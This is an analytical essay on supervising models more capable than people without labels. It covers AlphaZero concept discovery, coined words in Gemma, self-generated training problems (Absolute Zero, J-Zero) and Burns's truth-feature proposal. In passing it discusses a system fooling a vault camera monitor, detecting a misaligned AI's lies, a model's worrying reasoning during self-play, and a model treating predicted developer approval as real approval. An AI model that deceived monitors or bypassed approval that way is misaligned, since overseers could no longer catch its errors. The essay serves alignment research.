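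*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as the claim that images, text and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that neural networks converge on a common representation of it as they grow and improve. One test of convergence is whether two models place the same items close together.

Two models can represent different concepts even when their distances between images are similar. For images that differ in position, $u$, and colour, $v$, the blends $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ give exactly the same distances between images as $u$ and $v$ do. A test based on distances would therefore find a perfect match between a model that represents position and colour and one that represents the blends. Someone with labels could recover position from either model, but a method that looks for the most prominent feature might find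 position in one and a blend in the other.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more broadly that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing. It also cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as a technical challenge to that hypothesis.

Chess offers more direct evidence that human and model concepts overlap. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes accurately recovered many human chess concepts from its network, and that an unsupervised technique found several more features people could interpret. Finding human concepts in a language model would be less surprising, because people wrote much of its training text.

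### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero also seems to use ideas that the best human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas without naming any in advance. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen continuation, $z_t^+$, with those along a worse one, $z_t^-$. They searched for a direction $v$, using as few of the network's features as possible, for which

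$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Such a direction measures something that is at least as strong in AlphaZero's choice as in the alternative throughout the sequence. The method resembles CCS, but the contrast comes from AlphaZero's preferences instead of a pair of opposed answers that people wrote. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study with an argument by Burns, who led the work on CCS, that unsupervised concept discovery should scale to superhuman systems.

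The researchers looked for concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from example positions, and 97.6% of the candidates failed this test. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because features drawn from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe them better than features drawn from human games.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. Together, the four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

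Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Studying the solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have made the result more convincing.

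In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. They also accept that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar principles in positions where people wouldn't think of applying them. Whether the result counts as a new concept or a new use of old ones is partly a matter of definition, but in either case people couldn't have asked AlphaZero for it by name.

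The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn, because the researchers selected teachable ones. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a superhuman system whose discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions.

Researchers have proposed similar tests of whether someone has learned a machine's concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests checking whether the person can predict how the machine would classify new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring that people can use what they learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before. The grandmasters' results are some evidence that they met both standards, but only because AlphaZero's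 moves can be trusted as correct answers. AlphaZero's strength at chess is easy to measure, and there is no comparable measure for most moral or political judgements.

### New words for a model's concepts

If people lack a word for something a model represents, they could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend this for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts they want to teach machines. They grant that a long description in existing words may be able to convey any concept, but it would be cumbersome and harder to combine with other words than a single word like "house", which forms "houseboat" and "courthouse".

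They also reject the idea that larger models will end up sharing our concepts. They predict that the gap between machine and human concepts could narrow as machines approach human ability, but will probably widen again once machines surpass it. The evidence from chess is mixed, since AlphaZero has many human concepts as well as some apparently unfamiliar ones.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, by training only the numbers that represent each word. Each training example paired a request containing the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with a response that had the desired property and one that didn't. They used 2,100 examples per word for seven simple properties, including flattery, brevity and incorrectness. On average, the new word moved the model's behaviour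 92% of the way from its usual level to that of the training examples.

This method still uses labels, in the form of paired responses. It could probably have taught a model to prefer poems about the sun, which the word "better" failed to do. For a property that people can't recognise, a machine would have to supply the examples. In one experiment, the researchers trained a new word for responses to which a stronger model assigned a higher probability. The word gave them some control over this property, which examples in a prompt generally didn't.

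People can use such a word without understanding it. When researchers asked Gemma what the word for incorrect answers meant, it described truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. A reader would conclude that the word meant gibberish. Yet when they replaced the word in prompts with Gemma's longer descriptions of it, the answers were even more incorrect than the training examples.

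Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. An ordinary English word can therefore affect models in ways no person would guess, which is a risk for anyone who writes a prompt template. These experiments are weaker evidence that models have concepts people don't, because people already had words for most of the properties, such as brevity.

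### Replacing a missing concept with many narrow questions

People can often ask about the effects of something without having a concept of it. Before anyone knew about radiation, a person could have asked whether carrying a certain rock in a pocket would make them ill. A model that knew enough physics could have answered correctly.

Suppose people try to replace a missing concept with many yes/no questions, $h_1, \dots, h_k$, and let $m$ be the distinction that only the model draws. The answers determine $m$ only if any two situations with the same answers also have the same value of $m$. Twenty questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of answers, so they can express many distinctions. But people would also have to know which combinations go with which value of $m$, and that is the concept they lack.

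People may not need to learn a model's concepts if they can consult the model every time. A chess player with access to AlphaZero can keep asking for the best move. A player who has to plan alone must anticipate the opponent's replies, and three plausible replies to each of five moves make 243 lines of play. A concept lets the player judge the plan without checking every line.

Asking many questions also creates more chances for error. If a decision depends on 100 answers, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 37%.

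The most serious problem is a danger that nobody thinks to ask about. The vault's owners could ask whether the diamond is a fake and whether the camera is pointing at a picture, but a capable system might use a trick they didn't ask about. Christiano and colleagues would therefore ask whether the video looks normal for the normal reason. If it didn't, the model wouldn't have to explain the cause, only say that it was beyond human understanding. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, keeps the aim of separating cases where the diamond stays in the vault from those where it only appears to.

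Asking whether a familiar explanation is true is the most promising substitute for a missing concept, because that one question covers every departure from the explanation, including those people couldn't describe. But it works only if the explanation is detailed enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain. If the machines make Bob name Paris as the capital of France, the model should reveal that he didn't answer from memory. If they make Bob choose 7 when asked for a random number, the researchers would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no more detailed account of how such choices are normally made. Machines that influenced only Bob's random choices could therefore go unreported.

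Some questions may require concepts that people don't yet have, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues suggest postponing such judgements. AI systems would use narrow questions to keep people safe, and people would leave the decision to later versions of themselves, who could pass it on again as they learned more. The plan assumes that keeping people safe is relatively easy. Small mistakes in choosing whom to trust could also add up as the decision is passed on.

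### Which superhuman uses this limits

For precise questions with definite answers, such as open problems in mathematics, the human framing is a minor obstacle. Finding a way to check the result is the larger one. The framing is a more serious limit when people use a label-free method to supervise a system more capable than they are.

Suppose developers train a reward model on the claim "Plan A is safer than Plan B". The word "safer" can cover dangers they have never heard of, as long as those dangers lead to harm they would recognise, such as illness. It gives much less guidance if a plan changes something they have no view about, because whether the change counts as harm then depends on the base model. The developers could ask about illness, deception or loss of control separately, but they would still have to notice that the plan raised a new question.

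People who want to learn new ideas from a model can't name those ideas in a prompt, so they need a different starting point. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices, which they knew were good because AlphaZero plays chess better than any person. To do the same in ethics or politics, researchers would first have to establish that the model's judgement was better than theirs.

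## Whether the model can write the specification itself

People have to start from questions they understand, but they might not have to write them. A language model could draft the principles for an assistant, invent the problems it trains on, or present several candidate concepts and let a person choose one. In each case, people would still make some of the decisions, which may be the hard ones.

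### Principles that a model drafts

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges which replies follow it. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which of two replies follows a given constitution more closely. Developers would then train a reward model and an assistant on those labels, as Wen's team did with a single sentence in place of a constitution. People would still write the constitution and check how the model interprets it.

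A developer could also ask a model to write the constitution. The model would probably produce a sensible list of principles, since its training text includes many professional codes and arguments about ethics. But the request is itself a specification. "Write principles for an assistant that doctors will find useful" and "Write principles for an assistant that patients can trust" would probably lead to different lists, and the developer has to choose which request to make.

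A model also can't write a preference it has no information about. If the person who loves poems about the sun asked for principles of good poetry, the model would presumably mention imagery and rhythm rather than the sun. If that person marked the winner in ten pairs of poems, the model might work out the rule, because an unrelated property has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten choices. It could then write "prefer the poem that mentions the sun", which the person could read and correct. This would be a good use of a model, but it depends on labels, because each of the ten choices is one.

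Drafting may be more useful when people have a principle but haven't noticed that it is vague. Suppose someone asks an assistant which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. "Be helpful and harmless" could support either a full answer, which prevents accidents, or a refusal. A model could look for such cases and write one version of the principle for each reading, so that the developers can choose. But this depends on the model detecting the ambiguity, which it may miss if it already applies the wrong reading.

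Good wording can also fail. Wen's team ran their tests without examples using a highly optimised prompt that turns Anthropic's base models into general assistants, and accuracy was still often no better than guessing. Since models can't reliably tell which version of a prompt will work best, a developer without labels would have to choose among a model's drafts mostly by reading them.

### Problems that a model invents

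Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own training problems. Each one involves a short program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number, the input 3 and the output 6. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives the stated output, or write the program from several examples and a description. For the first two kinds of problem, training works as follows:

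1. The model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system discards the problem if the program fails, uses a banned package, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model both for correct answers and for problems that it solves only some of the time.

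If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing the problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in four of eight attempts scores 0.5, and one that it solves in one of eight scores 0.875. The formula gives the highest scores to problems that the model nearly always fails, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

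The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although the model had trained only on programs. Its overall average of 50.4% beat the 48.6% of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, rising from 16.0% to 19.2%, and training on human-collected problems did slightly better, at 20.5%.

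People supplied only one problem, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers think the model could have started without it. But they also chose the programming language, the three kinds of problem, the prompts, the banned packages, the test for consistent outputs and the reward formula. Python determines which answers are right, so the model does receive labels from outside, though people don't have to produce them one at a time.

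Python also checks only part of what people care about. The researchers report that the Llama version occasionally wrote worrying things in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The reward covered correct answers, useful problems and proper formatting, so it did not discourage such reasoning.

### How much depends on the filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the filter on problems matters more than the reward for solving them. Their model wrote programs and predicted the outputs. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. In some runs, the model was rewarded for predicting the true output. In others, it answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it.

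The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, where every program outputs exactly one whole number. The ranges below cover runs that differed in how they rewarded problem writing.

| Filter | Reward for solving | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
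| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |
| Before training | – | About 0.14 | About 0.53 |

With the filter on, the model did almost as well without the true outputs as with them. Training in Python failed without the filter, even when the true outputs determined the reward, because the model filled its training set with programs whose output varied from run to run. The tiny language has no such programs, so training on true outputs was safe there without a filter. Rewarding agreement failed in both languages because 16 identical wrong answers get the maximum reward.

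A person can write the filter's rule without solving any problems, since it requires only that each problem have a stable answer. But a machine must be able to enforce the rule. When the researchers let in 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the model's agreement with itself and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test scores still looked normal. For a question such as which of two plans is fairer, no program can confirm that a stable answer exists.

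R-Zero, another system of this kind, does not use Python. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, answers them. A majority vote replaces the answer key. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds. Some later systems use human material again. The one in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few examples from people. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SPICE still depends on what people have written, because it builds its problems from existing documents.

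### Training the judge as well

For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a system needs something to score the answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, added a third model to the Challenger and Solver, called the Judge, and trained it along with them. Training the Judge on its own verdicts could reinforce its biases, so they gave it pairs of answers that two rules had put in order:

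- The Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

To check these rules, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It agreed with the rule about the Solver in 87.9% of cases at first and about 66% later. In the first round, it agreed with the rule about subtasks in only 21.1% of cases, so the opposite rule would have been right nearly four times out of five. Agreement with the subtask rule passed 50% in the fourth round and eventually reached 70–80%, once the Solver was good enough at the subtasks.

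The system improved for all ten rounds. It started from a 4-billion-parameter base model, and its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a fixed Judge, the scores reached 52.7 and 16.4, so a fixed Judge accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. That Judge was a publicly available reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data, so the system relied on a good deal of human judgement from the start.

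People also decided when to stop each run. The researchers ended it when the average benchmark score began to fall, and kept the best version. This method requires benchmarks that somebody else has built and a way to score them.

### A list of features that behave like truth

Instead of writing a specification, people might choose from a list. Burns made a proposal along these lines in 2022 for language models far more capable than people. It depends on four hypotheses:

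1. On a typical question, such a model keeps track of only a few features that behave like truth, such as whether a claim is true and whether a person would believe it.
2. A search can find them all, for instance by looking for one feature that obeys the rules of logic, then for another that isn't correlated with it, and so on.
3. One of these features is what the model itself takes to be true.
4. People can work out which one it is without labels.

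Choosing one of $k$ features takes $\log_2 k$ bits, so choosing from a list of eight takes 3. Burns expected to need between 1 and 3 bits, and thought that even 10, enough to choose among 1,024 features, would probably not be much harder. If the search also leaves open which side of each feature means "true", as CCS does, the choice takes one more bit.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* replies that the list would be long, because models also represent the beliefs of many people. It also cites earlier work by Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy, so even a search that seems to have succeeded may have more than one answer.

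The two sides are partly discussing different cases. Burns accepted that a model can represent what Bill Gates would think of a claim, but doubted that it would do so on a random question unless the prompt mentioned him. The experiments with Alice mention her in every prompt, so they fit that exception. They also used models that were less capable than people. Still, a real document often makes clear who is speaking, and then the speaker's beliefs are worth tracking.

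Twenty bits are enough to pick one feature from a list of a million, but those bits can be hard to get. A person provides one by answering a question that divides the remaining features in half, such as whether a particular claim is true. If the remaining features match on every claim the person can judge, no such question is available, and the person may be unable to provide even one bit.

### Combining the features instead of choosing

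Canavan and colleagues instead combined probes into ensembles, which resisted a competing feature in some tests but not in others. The ensembles add the probes' scores together rather than showing a person the alternatives, so the right concept has to outweigh the others in the total. In the version without labels, every probe gets a weight of 1 or −1, so a perfect truth probe would count no more than any other. Some probes also have more influence because they produce larger scores. When the researchers rescaled the scores to correct for this, the results on the professor test got worse.

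The results give reason to doubt that such a vote will select truth, but they are less relevant to Burns's proposal, in which a person chooses a feature. A closer test would keep the probes separate and measure how often a person could pick the right one using only easy questions.

### When the features differ only on hard questions

Suppose the list is down to two features, "this is true" and "an expert would believe this", and they agree on every question that experts can settle. Burns suggested comparing their confidence on questions that only the model can answer. The expert-belief feature should be close to 50/50 on these, because experts don't know the answers, while the truth feature should clearly favor one answer.

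This could work where people know they are ignorant, but not where they are confident and wrong, because both features would then give high-confidence answers and a person would prefer the one that matched the experts. CCS may also hide the difference in confidence between the features, since its confidence loss pushes a probe away from 50/50 on the questions it trains on.

Burns also considered a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. If such an AI has to know when it is lying, its lies should be easier to predict from its representations than from an honest AI's, and this difference might distinguish the two. Burns presented this only as a rough sketch. It assumes that people have already found both features and that lying leaves such a trace.

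People can answer some questions by waiting. If the two features disagree about next year's harvest, people can check which was right after the harvest. But that result is still a label, only a late one, and it can't distinguish "this is true" from "people will come to believe this" when the measurements are misleading.

A cautious developer could also avoid choosing among the features and approve a plan only if every feature on the list classifies it as safe. If truth is one of those features, this rule excludes any plan that the model believes is unsafe. But one mistaken feature can block a good plan. If each of eight features independently rejected 10% of safe plans, only 43% of safe plans would be approved, and with 100 features almost none would. The rule would also give up much of the benefit of a model that knows more than people, because it would reject any plan that experts wrongly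 considered dangerous.

### The regress argument

In all of these schemes, people still write something or choose something. There is a general argument that they always will:

1. A model that writes a specification needs a standard for what makes a specification good.
2. If people provide that standard, they have written a specification one level up.
3. If a model provides it, that model needs a standard for good standards, and the problem repeats.
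4. So either people write something at some level, or the chain ends in a standard that nobody wrote for the purpose.

A model doesn't need written instructions for every word it reads. Someone who asks it for "good principles" can rely on the sense of "good" it learned from its training text, in which case the chain of instructions ends in the pretrained prior. Similarly, a developer who writes a constitution has no written standard for good constitutions and relies on judgement.

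The sun-poem task shows the limit of this reply. Another person might prefer poems about the moon, and both people might ask the same model, in the same words, whether a given sun poem or moon poem is better. The prior and the request are identical, so the model has no basis for treating the two people differently, and any single verdict will be wrong for one of them. Having the model write its own principles first doesn't help, because those principles would come from the same prior and request.

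In arithmetic, both people want the same answer, so the prior can end the chain without either of them losing out. "Helpful and harmless" is an intermediate case. People agree about many replies, which may be part of why one sentence was enough to train a good assistant. But they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and if they don't decide that themselves, the prior will determine it.

*Absolute Zero* ends the chain in a Python interpreter, whose results don't depend on the model's prior. This is safer where it is possible, but somebody still has to decide whether the interpreter measures what they want.

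### Writing a specification and accepting it

The regress argument is about where a specification comes from, not who may decide to use it. A lawyer can write every word of a will, and write it better than the client could, but it isn't the client's will until the client signs it. A model could likewise draft better principles than its developers and predict fairly well which ones they would accept. But if it treated that prediction as approval, it would remove the step where the developers could find out that the prediction was wrong.

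People can delegate some of these decisions. A company might let a model revise its own prompt templates as long as accuracy on 200 questions with known answers doesn't fall. The company no longer has to approve each template, but it still has to specify the 200 questions and the rule for using them. A revision that makes answers worse only on questions harder than those 200 would pass.

People also gain little from the authority to approve a specification if they can't tell what it will do. "An answer assembled from smaller parts is better than one written in a single attempt" sounds reasonable, and many people would probably have approved it. Chu and colleagues found out how often this rule was wrong at first because they had a stronger model to compare the answers. If the system had been more capable than any available judge, they would have had to decide whether to approve the rule just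 by reading it.
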